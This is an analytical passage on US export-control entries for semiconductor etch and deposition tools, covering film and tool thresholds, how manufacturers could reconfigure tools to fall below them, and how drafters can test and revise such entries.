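Ordinary tungsten CVD coats the walls and floor of a hole at the same time, often leaving a seam where the films on opposite walls meet. Selective growth starts on the metal at the bottom and fills the hole upward without depositing on the insulating walls, so the plug needs no liner. In the earlier example, a 4 nm liner in a contact 16 nm wide left tungsten in only 25% of the cross-section. If the liner carries almost no current, filling the whole hole with tungsten cuts the plug's resistance to about a quarter.

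Neither 3B001.d.2 nor 3B001.d.12, which covers selective tungsten or molybdenum growth without a barrier, defines how selective the growth must be. Engineers often calculate it from the thickness on each surface:

selectivity = (wanted thickness − unwanted thickness) ÷ (wanted thickness + unwanted thickness)

A process that deposits 20 nm on metal and 1 nm on the insulator scores 19 ÷ 21, or 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score usually falls as the film gets thicker, because stray grains on the insulator start to grow too. It also depends on how well the factory cleans the surfaces first. The drafter could have set a minimum score at a stated thickness. Without one, a maker whose process leaves scattered grains on the walls has some room to argue that its tool isn't selective.

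BIS's choice of metals has stayed relevant despite the missing number. Lam's ALD tool for molybdenum and the ruthenium chamber on Applied Materials' 2 nm Endura both came out after BIS listed those metals. BIS will need to add another metal if chipmakers adopt a different one for the narrowest wires.

### Steps in a sequence

Some tools stand out by the combination of jobs they do. Paragraph 3B001.d.3 covers equipment designed to make a metal contact in a single chamber by performing two steps:

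- depositing a tungsten layer from an organometallic compound, with the wafer above 100 °C and below 500 °C
- treating the surface with a plasma of hydrogen, hydrogen and nitrogen, or ammonia

The usual tungsten precursor is tungsten hexafluoride. Its fluorine can attack the materials under the contact, so factories first deposit a protective liner of titanium nitride. A fluorine-free organometallic precursor, a compound with a metal atom bonded to carbon, lets them use a thin layer of tungsten as the liner instead. This precursor tends to leave carbon in the film, which raises the resistance. A hydrogen plasma can remove some of that carbon and can also strip oxide from the metal below.

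The liner matters because current has to pass through it at the bottom of the contact. The resistance of a flat layer is its resistivity multiplied by its thickness and divided by its area. A liner 4 nm thick at the bottom of a round contact 16 nm wide has an area of about 200 square nanometres. At 200 microhm-centimetres, a plausible resistivity for thin titanium nitride, it adds about 40 ohms. A tungsten layer of the same thickness, at 20 microhm-centimetres, adds about 4 ohms.

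Paragraph 3B001.d.4.a covers a related process spread over several chambers. It requires a hydrogen-based plasma, an oxygen or ozone plasma, and tungsten deposition, but the tungsten can come from any precursor. If a cluster runs the hydrogen treatment in one chamber, deposits tungsten from an organometallic precursor in another, and has no oxygen or ozone plasma, it fails d.3 because it uses two chambers and d.4.a because it lacks the oxygen or ozone step.

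The temperature windows exclude very little. Below 100 °C many precursors react too slowly to be useful, and well above 500 °C the heat can damage metal already on the wafer, so most contact metal goes down between those limits anyway. The pressure windows elsewhere in d.4 are just as wide. They look precise in pascals but are round numbers in torr, the unit that engineers generally use:

- for sputtered cobalt or copper, 133.3 millipascals to 13.33 pascals, or 1 to 100 millitorr
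- for cobalt or ruthenium from an organometallic compound, 133.3 pascals to 13.33 kilopascals, or 1 to 100 torr

The highest pressure in each range is 100 times the lowest. The ranges distinguish sputtering from chemical deposition but not new tools from old ones, so a maker that confirms its tool is within a range learns little about whether BIS meant to control it.

The tools differ in which chambers they have. Paragraph 3B001.d.4.d covers equipment designed to make copper wires by depositing a cobalt or ruthenium layer from an organometallic compound and sputtering copper. The text lists the steps in that order but doesn't require it. The Endura that Applied Materials described for 20 to 39 nm nodes has chambers for sputtering tantalum nitride and copper, so it meets the copper condition but not the cobalt or ruthenium one. With an added chamber for depositing cobalt from an organometallic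 compound, it would meet both.

A deposition sequence depends partly on the machine, which has the chambers, plasma sources and gas lines, and partly on the recipe, which sets the order of the steps, the wafer temperature and the gas in each chamber. An entry that defines a tool by its sequence works best when one of the steps needs a chamber that chipmakers don't buy for mature production lines.

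### Film properties and the space they fill

An entry for insulating films can combine the film's dielectric constant with the dimensions of the gap it fills. Paragraph 3B001.d.14 covers the deposition of films containing silicon and carbon using remotely generated radicals. The film must have a dielectric constant below 4.4 and be deposited in features with an aspect ratio above 5:1, openings under 35 nm and a feature-to-feature pitch under 45 nm. The second-tier version, 3B993.d.1, raises the limits to 5.3 for the dielectric constant, 70 nm for the opening and 100 nm for the pitch.

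Chipmakers use such films, for example, as spacers, which insulate a transistor's gate from the metal contact beside it. The gate and the contact act as the plates of an unwanted capacitor, and the circuit wastes time and energy charging it every time the transistor switches. Its capacitance is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. Silicon nitride, a common spacer on older chips, has a constant of about 7. At the same thickness, a film at 5.3 has 24% less capacitance and one at 4.4 has 37% less. Smaller chips need the lower constant because their spacers are thinner.

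The film's dielectric constant depends heavily on the recipe. More carbon generally lowers it and more nitrogen raises it, so an operator may be able to lower the constant from 4.8 to 4.3 in the same chamber by changing the gas flows. The remote plasma source is part of the machine, and it keeps most ions from reaching the film and breaking the carbon bonds that keep the constant low.

Geometry ties the film to a generation of chips only if the reader knows which features to measure. TSMC's gates were about 117 nm apart at the 28 nm node, 90 nm at 16 nm and 57 nm at 7 nm. If "feature" means a gate, the second-tier pitch limit of 100 nm falls between the 28 nm and 16 nm generations, and the first-tier limit of 45 nm is too tight to cover a 7 nm line. If it means a fin, a 7 nm line falls within the 45 nm limit, because its fins are only about 30 nm apart. The text doesn't define "feature",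 and the Bureau of Industry and Security's original justification for the control, that the process "promotes good cycle stability of the film", doesn't identify a structure either.

The two tiers started as one paragraph. In December 2024, BIS moved a control much like the original to the second tier because factories already used the tools for older chips. It wrote tighter limits for the first tier. Paragraph 3B993.d.2 covers batch furnaces that deposit a similar film. It uses the second-tier limits for dielectric constant, opening and pitch, but adds a wafer temperature between 400 and 650 °C, which suits a furnace.

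Two other first-tier paragraphs cover insulators between metal wires, where neighbouring wires also act as capacitor plates. Paragraph 3B001.d.15 requires a dielectric constant below 3.3 in gaps under 25 nm wide. The newer 3B001.d.17 requires less than 3.0 for a film between 6 and 20 nm thick, on metal features with a pitch under 24 nm. BIS explains that d.15 covers films that have a low constant as soon as the tool deposits them, while d.17 covers films that reach it only after curing with ultraviolet light.

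Curing can drive out part of the film and leave tiny pores. Empty space has a dielectric constant of 1, so pores lower the film's average. As a rough estimate, if the solid has a constant of 3.3 and pores take up 15% of the film, the average is 0.85 × 3.3 + 0.15 × 1, or about 2.96. But pores also absorb moisture, which raises the average because water has a constant of about 80. BIS therefore requires the deposition chamber and the curing lamp to share a platform, as they do in the most advanced equipment, so that the wafer doesn't pick up moisture between the two. The shared platform is a feature of the machine and is easy to check, while the dielectric constant depends mostly on the recipe and the wire pitch is set by the customer's chip design.

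Paragraph d.17 is aimed at the newest chips. The tightest wires at TSMC's 7 nm node have a pitch of about 40 nm, far outside the 24 nm limit. The paragraph's aspect ratio, "equal to or greater than 1:1.8", is ambiguous. If depth comes first, as elsewhere, the features only need to be 0.56 times as deep as they are wide. If width comes first, they must be 1.8 times as deep as they are wide, but then a deeper feature, such as 1:3, has a smaller ratio. A drafter can avoid this ambiguity by always writing the ratio as a number to one and stating once that depth comes first.

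A carbon hard mask is a tough layer that protects the material beneath it during a deep etch. The factory strips it off afterwards, so it has no electrical function in the finished chip. Photoresist alone would wear away long before the etch reached the bottom. The necessary mask thickness is the hole's depth divided by the etch's selectivity to the mask. If the selectivity is 4:1, etching a hole 8 micrometres deep consumes 2 micrometres of carbon.

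Paragraph 3B001.d.5 covers tools for plasma-enhanced CVD of carbon hard masks more than 2 micrometres thick, with a density above 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre. The second-tier 3B993.d.3 covers tools for any kind of CVD of carbon hard masks with a density above 1.6, whatever their thickness. Thick masks are mainly suited to the deep holes in memory chips. Thinner ones also help factories split a pattern into several rounds of lithography and etching, which BIS cites as the reason for the second-tier paragraph. Denser carbon usually etches more slowly, so it keeps the pattern's edges sharper.

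The two density thresholds are only about 6% apart, so a measurement error of just over 3% could put a film with a true density of 1.65 above 1.7 or below 1.6. Neither paragraph specifies how to measure density. A film's density depends on the recipe, since a hotter wafer or more energetic ions usually produce a denser film. Its thickness depends mostly on how long the deposition runs, although a tool for thick masks must also keep stress from cracking or peeling the film. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that smaller features also need a more transparent mask, presumably so that the lithography machine can detect alignment marks through it. Transparency would be a useful extra condition, because dense carbon tends to be dark and a film that is both dense and transparent is harder to make.

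The second-tier paragraph refers to a "carbon material layer" and sets no upper limit on density. Diamond has a density of about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre, so a reactor that grows it to carry heat away from power chips could meet the paragraph's criteria.

An entry can also specify the purity of the film. Paragraph 3B001.d.10 covers plasma-enhanced ALD or CVD of tungsten with fewer than 10¹⁹ fluorine atoms per cubic centimetre. Solid tungsten has about 6.3 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre, so the limit is roughly one fluorine atom for every 6,300 tungsten atoms. Leftover fluorine can migrate and damage nearby insulators. A laboratory can measure the fluorine concentration by sputtering through the film and measuring the masses of the atoms that come off, but the concentration depends on the precursor, temperature and plasma treatment as well as the chamber.

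### A film's function in a transistor

Paragraph 3B001.d.8 describes a film by its function in a transistor. It covers ALD tools for a "work function metal", which a technical note defines as a material that controls the transistor's threshold voltage. The metal must be titanium-aluminium carbide and enable a work function above 4.0 electronvolts. The tool must also have more than one metal source, including one for an aluminium precursor, and a precursor vessel that can run above 30 °C.

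The work function is the energy needed to pull an electron out of a metal. Raising the work function of the gate metal by 0.1 eV raises the threshold voltage of an n-type transistor, in which electrons carry the current, by about 0.1 volts. In a good transistor, the off-state leakage current falls tenfold for roughly every 65 millivolts of extra threshold, so a shift of 0.1 volts changes the leakage by a factor of 10^(100 ÷ 65), or about 35. But a higher threshold also makes the transistor slower, so the factory has to set the work function precisely.

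For n-type transistors, the most useful work functions are near 4.05 eV, the energy at the edge of silicon's conduction band. Aluminium lowers the gate's work function towards that value. Titanium nitride without aluminium usually has a work function well above 4.5 eV, so it satisfies "greater than 4.0 eV" more easily than the film BIS named. The threshold excludes almost no gate metal in common use, yet a film at 3.95 eV, only slightly below the ideal value, would fall outside the paragraph. A ceiling of perhaps 4.5 eV would have described n-type gate metals much better.

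The other conditions do the most to limit which tools the entry covers. Planar transistors also need a work function metal, but chipmakers can often sputter it. Sputtering coats the sides of a fin unevenly and can't reach the underside of a silicon sheet, so chipmakers need ALD for FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors. The aluminium source is also useful to an inspector because it requires its own vessel and gas line. The 30 °C condition is weaker because that temperature is only slightly above the factory floor's.

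The work function changes with the proportion of aluminium in the film, the film's thickness, the insulator beneath it and any later heating, so two factories could run identical tools and report different values. To get a repeatable figure, the drafter would need to specify a test structure, including the insulator and the heat treatment.

### Getting the precursor to the wafer

The DRAM capacitor in the earlier example, a hole 40 nm wide and 1,200 nm deep, has about 151,000 square nanometres of wall. Treating the walls as a flat plate with a 5 nm insulator gives a capacitance of about 10.7 femtofarads if the insulator's dielectric constant is 40, and 9.3 if it is 35. To store the same charge at the lower constant, the hole would have to be about 1,370 nm deep.

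Paragraph 3B001.d.19 covers tools that deposit an insulator with a dielectric constant above 40 in features with a depth-to-width ratio above 200:1. Paragraph 3B993.d.4 lowers these limits to 35 and 50:1. Under both paragraphs, the tool must deposit a conformal film (one of even thickness on every surface) in a single chamber and use direct liquid injection of more than two metal precursors, although BIS gives the number as two in its explanation.

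In a conventional system, a carrier gas picks up vapour from a heated container of precursor. Some heavy metal compounds evaporate so slowly that they need a very hot container, but they break down if they stay hot for long. Direct liquid injection keeps the liquid cool, then sprays a measured amount into a hot vaporiser just before the chamber. BIS included direct liquid injection because deep holes have a lot of surface to coat.

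If holes take up half of the wafer's surface, the earlier formula for the walls of a round hole gives a total wall area about 100 times that of the flat wafer at an aspect ratio of 50:1, and 400 times at 200:1. The molecules also take longer to reach the bottom. In simple models of ALD, the exposure needed to coat a deep hole rises roughly with the square of the aspect ratio, so a 200:1 hole needs about 16 times the exposure of a 50:1 hole. A tool that supplies vapour too slowly can still coat the hole, but each cycle takes too long for mass production.

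The injection hardware is easy to check, but the dielectric constant is a much less reliable parameter. Zirconium oxide reaches a constant of around 40 only in certain crystal forms, which depend on the film's thickness and sometimes on heating in another machine. Chipmakers also insert thin layers of aluminium oxide to reduce leakage. For a stack, the overall constant is the total thickness divided by the sum of each layer's thickness over its own constant. With 4.7 nm of zirconium oxide at 42 and 0.3 nm of aluminium oxide at 9, this gives:

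5.0 ÷ (4.7 ÷ 42 + 0.3 ÷ 9) = 34.4

The main layer exceeds the first-tier threshold, but the whole stack falls below even the second-tier threshold. The entries refer to "a conformal dielectric film" and do not specify whether to measure the main layer or the stack.

BIS associates 50:1 with advanced DRAM and 200:1 with 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells and was still in development when the rule came out. BIS therefore wrote the first-tier paragraph for a future product and left tools for the DRAM of 2024 to the second tier. This put a control in place before a large market existed, when it would disrupt little trade. But if chipmakers settle on a different insulator or a shallower design, the first-tier paragraph will not cover any tools they need.

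Paragraph 3B001.d.18 uses precursor delivery to define metal deposition tools. It covers tools for ALD of molybdenum or ruthenium with a metal precursor source that can run above 75 °C and a chamber that uses a hydrogen-containing gas at 4 kilopascals (30 torr) or more. The source needs heat because many molybdenum precursors are solids that give off too little vapour at room temperature. Hydrogen strips the other elements from the precursor and leaves the metal behind, and a higher pressure supplies more hydrogen. BIS wrote the paragraph for metals used in advanced memory, to go beyond the existing controls on selective molybdenum deposition and on ruthenium deposition from organometallic compounds.

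In 3D NAND, these metals can form the word lines, the horizontal conductors that select a layer of cells. If a word line is 20 nm high and tungsten needs a 3 nm barrier above and below, only 14 nm of its height is tungsten. A metal that needs no barrier can fill all 20 nm. Since tungsten and molybdenum have similar resistivities in bulk, the extra metal alone cuts the resistance by about 30%.

The heater rating in d.18 is a property of the machine or its precursor supply (a note covers sources placed elsewhere in the factory). The pressure is a setting, but it is harder to change than most because a chamber needs suitable pumps, valves and safety equipment to run hydrogen at 30 torr.

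Paragraph 3B001.d.9 defines the tool only by its hardware and doesn't name a film. It covers any spatial ALD tool that rotates the wafer through separate gas zones and has a plasma source. Rotating the wafer this way avoids filling and flushing the whole chamber for every cycle. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the listed features keep unwanted particles low enough for advanced chips. The wording is easy to apply, but it would also cover the same machine if an older factory bought it for speed.

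### Paired thresholds

Three kinds of deposition tool appear in both tiers with different limits. The gaps range from 6% for carbon density to a factor of four for capacitor aspect ratio. For silicon-carbon films and capacitor insulators, the second-tier text excludes tools that meet the first-tier paragraph. The second-tier carbon text has no such exclusion, so a tool for dense, thick masks fits both descriptions, and the exporter has to apply the first-tier one. The table gives the limits in the eCFR as of 12 August 2026.

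| Tool and condition | First tier (3B001) | Second tier (3B993) | What mainly determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silicon-carbon films from remote radicals** | **d.14** | **d.1** | |
| Dielectric constant | Below 4.4 | Below 5.3 | Recipe |
| Width of opening | Under 35 nm | Under 70 nm | Chip design |
| Feature-to-feature pitch | Under 45 nm | Under 100 nm | Chip design |
| Aspect ratio | Above 5:1 | Above 5:1 | Chip design |
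| **Carbon layers** | **d.5** | **d.3** | |
| Method | Plasma-enhanced CVD | Any CVD | Machine |
| Density | Above 1.7 g/cm³ | Above 1.6 g/cm³ | Recipe |
| Thickness | Over 2 micrometres | No limit | Recipe |
| **Capacitor insulators** | **d.19** | **d.4** | |
| Dielectric constant | Above 40 | Above 35 | Recipe and later heating |
| Aspect ratio | Above 200:1 | Above 50:1 | Chip design, within the limits of the machine's vapour supply |
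| Metal precursors by liquid injection | More than two | More than two | Machine |

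## Testing a draft against tools reconfigured to fall below it

Once BIS publishes a threshold, any toolmaker can work out how far it would have to change a machine to fall below it. A drafter should do the same calculation before publication, by asking three questions about each condition in the draft:

- What would a maker have to change for the tool to miss this condition?
- How much performance would the tool lose?
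- Could the maker or the owner reverse the change after delivery?

A condition achieves little if missing it costs almost nothing, or if a technician can restore the missing feature on site.

An "all of the following" list is only as strong as the condition a maker can miss with the least loss of output. Suppose a draft has three conditions, and missing them would reduce a tool's output by 2%, 10% and 40%. The maker needs to miss only one, so it can avoid the control by giving up 2% of output. Under "any of the following", it would have to miss all three, which would leave 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 53%, of the output. But an "any" list also covers a far larger number of mature tools, so the drafter can't simply swap one phrase for the other. The drafter usually chooses between dropping the 2% condition, which widens the entry, and tightening it until missing it would greatly reduce output.

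### Nvidia's A800 and H800

The clearest documented case comes from AI chips. In October 2022, BIS controlled a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored 4,800 or more on a measure of processing power (trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each). Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing power but 400-gigabyte-a-second links. SemiAnalysis reported in October 2023 that the modified chips performed almost identically in real AI work and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. BIS removed the bandwidth condition that month.

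Asking the three questions would have exposed the weakness. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Nvidia would have had to give up roughly 70% of the chip's processing power to get below 4,800, but it only had to slow the links to get below 600 gigabytes a second. For the A100, reducing processing power was also an easy option, because its score of 4,992 was just 4% above the limit.

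SemiAnalysis thought Nvidia had no way around the new rules except to return to the performance of its 2017 chips. Nvidia soon designed the H20, which scored 2,368, under the revised text's limit of 2,400. A drafter who can't think of a way around a rule should therefore ask engineers who design the product to look for one.

### The anisotropic etch entry

An etch tool with one pulsed radio-frequency output, gas valves that switch in 280 milliseconds and a chuck with 20 heated elements narrowly meets all three conditions of 3B001.c.1.c. The table shows what happens when its maker changes one or two of these features, using the thresholds in the eCFR as of 12 August 2026. The times assume 100 etch cycles with four gas changes each.

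| Change | In 3B001.c.1.c? | In 3B993.c.3? | Likely cost | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 elements | No | Yes | Each element covers 5% more of the wafer | Replace the chuck |
| 9 elements | No | No | Each element covers 2.2 times as much of the wafer | Replace the chuck |
| All valves at 300 milliseconds | No | Yes | 8 more seconds per wafer | Replace a valve, or remove the delay if software adds it |
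| All valves at 500 milliseconds | No | No | 88 more seconds per wafer | The same |
| 19 elements and 300-millisecond valves | No | Yes | Both of the smaller losses | Either of the above moves it part of the way; both restore it |
| No pulsed output | No | No | Worse etching in narrow trenches | Replace the power supply, or enable pulsing if the hardware supports it |

Each change takes the tool out of the first tier, even though the tool still meets one or two of the three conditions. The limits are strict, so a valve that takes exactly 300 milliseconds doesn't meet "less than 300". Removing one heated element probably reduces performance the least, since the remaining 19 do nearly the same job.

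The second tier catches tools that narrowly miss the first. To escape both tiers by changing the chuck, the maker has to reduce it to 9 elements, which more than doubles the area each element must even out. But the second tier, 3B993, is looser than the first because it restricts only certain users and uses. The maker of the 19-element tool can sell it to other Chinese factories without a licence.

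The second tier does not cover tools without pulsing, so a tool with a continuous plasma falls outside both paragraphs even if it has 30 elements and the fastest valves on the market. Removing pulsing probably reduces performance more than the other ways of avoiding the controls, because pulsing matters so much in narrow trenches. That loss could shrink if makers found another way to get the same effect.

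The other second-tier paragraphs cover some of the remaining tools, but only those that etch dielectrics. 3B993.c.1 covers a 9-element etcher with fast valves and a pulsed output if it makes the deep, narrow holes described there, and 3B993.c.2 can cover a continuous-plasma tool designed for holes under 40 nm wide. An etcher for silicon or metal isn't covered by either paragraph and would normally fall under the residual entry, 3B991.

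Some of the entry's wording makes it harder to reconfigure a tool to fall below the control. The entry refers to "one or more" fast valves, so a single valve under 300 milliseconds meets the condition, and the maker has to slow every fast valve to avoid it. The entry also refers to "individually controllable" elements. Suppose a chuck has 24 heaters and the maker's software drives them in 12 pairs. BIS can argue that all 24 are individually controllable if the wiring lets each heater take its own setting, but there are only 12 controllable elements if the heaters are wired in pairs.

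The valve condition lacks a word like "controllable". A valve built to switch in 150 milliseconds may take 320 because the software delays it, and the entry doesn't specify which figure counts. A drafter could fix this by referring to the fastest switching time the installed hardware allows.

### Splitting a sequence between machines

A maker can also avoid a deposition entry that lists several process steps by splitting the steps among separate machines. 3B001.d.3 applies to a single chamber and 3B001.d.4 to several chambers or stations. If a company sells one machine that treats a contact with plasma and another that deposits the tungsten, neither machine performs the full sequence. BIS wrote d.4 to cover "equipment or systems", so it could argue that the two machines form a system, especially if the company sold them together, but the entry does not define "system".

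The harm from splitting a process between two machines depends on what happens to the wafer between them. A freshly cleaned metal surface grows a thin oxide in air, which adds resistance to the contact. The factory can clean the wafer again just before deposition, but that puts a cleaning chamber back on the second machine. The porous insulators in 3B001.d.17 can be damaged by moisture. If water took up 1% of a film that would otherwise have a dielectric constant of 2.8, a simple average would put the constant at 0.99 × 2.8 + 0.01 × 80, or about 3.6, well above the 3.0 limit. Splitting that process would ruin the film unless the later ultraviolet curing drove the water out. A sequence of steps is therefore a strong parameter only when the steps have to share a vacuum.

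The drafter should also check whether each part of a split sequence falls under its own entry. The epitaxy paragraph, 3B001.a.4, covers systems with both a preclean chamber and a growth chamber designed to run at 685 °C or below. If a maker delivered the growth chamber alone, the factory would need a separate machine to remove oxide from the wafer, and 3B993.p.3 covers equipment designed for that job. The split moves the system from the first tier to the second but does not free it from controls completely. However, a note exempts deposition equipment from p.3, so p.3 does not cover a deposition tool that can also remove oxide.

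BIS also controls some of the frames that join chambers together. Paragraph 3B001.e covers automatic vacuum handling systems designed to connect more than two functionally different tools from the first-tier epitaxy, implantation, etch and deposition paragraphs, so a frame can need a licence before any chamber is attached. A frame designed for only two such tools is outside the paragraph. One designed for three deposition chambers may be outside it too, since BIS treats deposition as a single function in its examples.

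### Moving a part elsewhere, or adding it later

3B001.d.18 has a note covering precursor sources in a sub-fab. Without it, a maker could have avoided the control by shipping the chamber alone and leaving the factory to install the heated source on another floor. The tool would have performed almost as well, as long as the factory heated the connecting pipe enough to stop the vapour condensing.

The note applies only to 3B001.d.18. Paragraph d.8 also depends on precursor equipment, including a vessel that can run above 30 °C, and d.19 depends on liquid injection of more than two metal precursors, but neither has a matching note. An exporter could argue that BIS included remote sources in d.18 and chose not to include them in d.8 and d.19. The argument is less useful in practice for d.19, because the vaporiser works best close to the chamber. A general note covering all of 3B001.d would remove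 the ambiguity.

A more ordinary route is to add a part after delivery. Lam was selling better temperature control as a field upgrade for its Kiyo etchers in 2008, long before these export controls existed. A maker could deliver an etcher with a 9-element chuck and ship a 20-element chuck a year later. The main safeguard is that the 3B001 heading also covers specially designed components, so the 20-element chuck can need its own licence unless an exclusion for parts applies.

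In December 2024, BIS gave 3B993 a narrower heading that covered equipment but did not mention components. A maker could therefore sell an uncontrolled tool and later sell the part that would have put it in the second tier. Base's *ECCN 3B993*, a 2026 online copy of the entry, has a heading that includes specially designed components and accessories. If the copy accurately reproduces current law, the part sold later now also falls under 3B993.

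Shipping a part separately may also help a foreign toolmaker keep its machine outside US rules, which can apply to a foreign-made machine if US-origin controlled content makes up enough of its value. BIS counts a US part towards that share only if the machine needs it to function, sales of the machine customarily include it, and the two are shipped together. An optional upgrade shipped later fails at least the last condition, so it doesn't count, though the part itself remains subject to US rules. The benefit is mostly limited to less advanced machines, because the content threshold no longer exempts first-tier tools bound for China if they contain a US-origin chip that is on the control list.

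No export occurs when a Chinese factory fits a Chinese-made chuck to a tool it already owns. The US definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in end use, so converting the tool to advanced-node production could still need a licence, but BIS would have to find out about the conversion to enforce this. In December 2024, BIS warned suppliers to watch for requests to service or upgrade a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use. The supplier must resolve its suspicion before going ahead. Complex tools need regular parts and maintenance, so the rule keeps some force long after the sale.

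### Software keys and dormant functions

Changes made in software can be cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose a maker ships an etcher whose power supply can pulse, but whose software keeps pulsing off until the customer buys a key. The tool has no working pulsed output when it is exported, but the maker could enable it the next day by emailing a short code, without sending anything more through customs.

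BIS set out rules for software keys in December 2024, in section 734.19(b) of its regulations. The section covers keys that allow someone to use software or hardware, or that renew an existing right to use it. Such a key needs the same level of authorisation as the product it unlocks, and a BIS licence for the product also covers the key. A key for hardware is classified under the matching software entry, so a key for an item in 5A992 falls under 5D992.

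The section also applies to machines customers already own. If a toolmaker sells yearly keys and BIS later adds the customer to its list of restricted companies, the toolmaker may need a licence to renew the key, even if the original sale needed none.

But a note excludes keys that "unlock dormant functionality", which describes the pulsing key exactly. BIS explains that in these cases the customer usually buys an extra feature for a product that already works, and it recognises that the feature can make an uncontrolled product controlled. Its existing policies on this vary by product category, and it did not want the new section to change them. The note adds only that new features may affect the item's classification. BIS asked for public comments on how the two kinds of key should relate.

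The treatment of an etch tool therefore has to be inferred from other entries, and the reading given here is not a published ruling. Once the key turns pulsing on, the tool meets 3B001.c.1.c. 3D002 covers software specially designed for using equipment in that part of the list, so the key would plausibly need a licence. A key that moved a tool only into the second tier is harder to classify, because 3D993 covers software for developing and producing second-tier tools but not software for using an etch or deposition tool.

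It is also unclear how to classify the locked machine at the time of sale. The etch paragraphs refer to power sources "with at least one pulsed RF output" and don't address an output that software has disabled. A drafter could solve both problems in the entry itself by counting any function that the installed hardware can perform, whether or not the software enables it. But toolmakers use the same hardware across their product lines, so this wording could catch mature tools that their owners will never unlock.

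### Scanners that gained capability after a legal sale

An April 2026 report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese chipmakers legally buying immersion scanners, then upgrading or repurposing them to make 7 nm chips. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its immersion scanner sales. The think tank estimates from these figures that China acquired about 90 scanners, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, and that they could support several million 7 nm wafers.

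That estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. At 275 wafers an hour, a scanner that never stopped would make about 2.4 million passes a year, and 90 scanners would make about 217 million. A 7 nm wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and repeating the dozen hardest layers two to four times brings the total to roughly 92 to 116 passes. If the new scanners did all of this work, they could process 1.9 to 2.4 million wafers a year. Reaching several million would require using other machines for the coarser layers and devoting every new scanner to 7 nm, but ASML's management said in October 2023 that the vast majority of its shipments to China were for older processes.

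The American Enterprise Institute doesn't identify the parts or software in the upgrades. Much of the gain it describes comes from multi-patterning, which builds up a fine pattern through several exposures and needs no change to the scanner. It also cites a machine designed for 28 nm that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was testing for 7 nm, but press reports identify that machine as Chinese-made. The case is strong evidence that buyers can get more from a legally sold tool than a threshold implies, but weaker evidence that anyone physically modified the tools.

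Multi-patterning uses up scanner time, so a faster scanner partly makes up for a less precise one. BIS therefore controls add-ons in 3B993.f.3, which covers commodities designed or modified to raise a listed scanner's output by more than 1%, measured in wafers per hour "averaged over any time interval". Parallel paragraphs cover software and technology. At 275 wafers an hour, a 1% increase could add about 24,000 passes a year on each machine.

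Because of the phrase about time intervals, a maker can't discount a short burst of speed by averaging it over a year, and it can't ignore reliability. A part that cuts a scanner's downtime from 3% to 1% leaves its top speed unchanged but raises its yearly output by about 2% (99 ÷ 97 ≈ 1.02), so the paragraph can cover that part.

The add-on control can also be avoided. Two separate upgrades of 0.9% each fall below the limit but together add 1.8%. The control also applies only to scanners in the two tiers, so it doesn't cover an add-on for a machine whose overlay error is above 2.40 nm. Improving that machine's overlay could be worth more than improving its speed. BIS partly covers overlay upgrades through 3B993.q.2, which lists measuring equipment that helps a scanner align its patterns.

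BIS has not written an equivalent for etch and deposition. A drafter could adapt the idea by controlling any part, software or technology designed to bring a tool up to a listed threshold. The paragraph would then cover a faster valve or an unlocking key without relying on the definition of "specially designed".

### The record on etch and deposition tools

There is much less public evidence of reconfigured etch and deposition tools. Neither SemiAnalysis nor the American Enterprise Institute names a toolmaker that removed a chuck element, slowed a valve, split a sequence or locked a function to get below a US threshold. BIS calls the scanner add-ons a "potential workaround" and warns about altered machines in general, without naming a case.

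The best-documented etch case involved a change of factory. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, reported that Lam could not ship a certain isotropic etch chamber, essential for gate-all-around transistors, from its US factories to China. Lam could legally sell the same chamber from its plant in Malaysia to an advanced Chinese factory, as long as no US persons took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. Because the chamber's specification was the same, no change to the technical parameters would have stopped the sale. BIS extended its reach over foreign-made tools in December 2024.

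Patel and colleagues also describe how a change in measurement took a process out of the controls. The 2022 rules covered an 18 nm DRAM process at CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. In 2023, BIS changed how it calculated the dimension, which put the same process just above the limit. CXMT also renamed it as a 19 nm process. This case involved the definition of a chip rather than a tool entry, but etch selectivity and hole width could shift in the same way if BIS changed how companies measure them.

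The lack of known etch and deposition cases doesn't show that none exist. Anyone can read Nvidia's data sheets and test its chips, whereas toolmakers configure machines for individual customers and treat the details as confidential. A tool might also have 19 heated elements for reasons unrelated to export controls. How easily toolmakers could make the changes in the table is an engineering inference, and how often they have made them is unknown.

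### The toolmakers' side

Selling a tool that falls below a published threshold is lawful if no other restriction applies. Toolmakers can fairly argue that thresholds exist to allow such sales. The statute behind the controls calls for a clear understanding, inside and outside government, of which items are controlled. An engineer who knows the limit can design an older-node product that stays under it, and a sales team can quote for it without asking BIS about every order. BIS allowed for such sales when it created the second tier.

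The companies' public statements don't suggest that they avoided every control by redesigning their tools. Applied Materials estimated in 2024 that trade rules had closed more than 10% of the Chinese market to it, according to an earnings call that Patel and colleagues quote. Lam lost a large Chinese NAND customer after the 2022 rules and replaced the sales with other business. Lam's executives also told investors that the company followed very strict guidelines and that customers used mature-node tools for advanced chips less often than people feared. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the lost sales suggest that a small modification doesn't always restore access to the market.

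The third question in the test, about reversal, helps separate ordinary compliance from evasion. Permanently leaving out a capability achieves the entry's purpose, but shipping it switched off with the expectation of switching it on later does not. A maker that knowingly helps a customer complete an unlicensed upgrade may also be breaking the law. If a tool that permanently falls just below the threshold can still do the job BIS wants to prevent, the threshold is wrong, and the drafter has to move it or choose another condition.

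## Correcting and updating an entry after it is published

BIS has controlled plasma etchers under paragraph 3B001.c in two periods, seven years apart and with quite different parameters. It dropped the first version after finding that a Chinese company made tools that met its parameters. It has already revised the second version and the deposition entries next to it, but some of the wording still doesn't match what BIS says it meant.

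### The first control on plasma etchers

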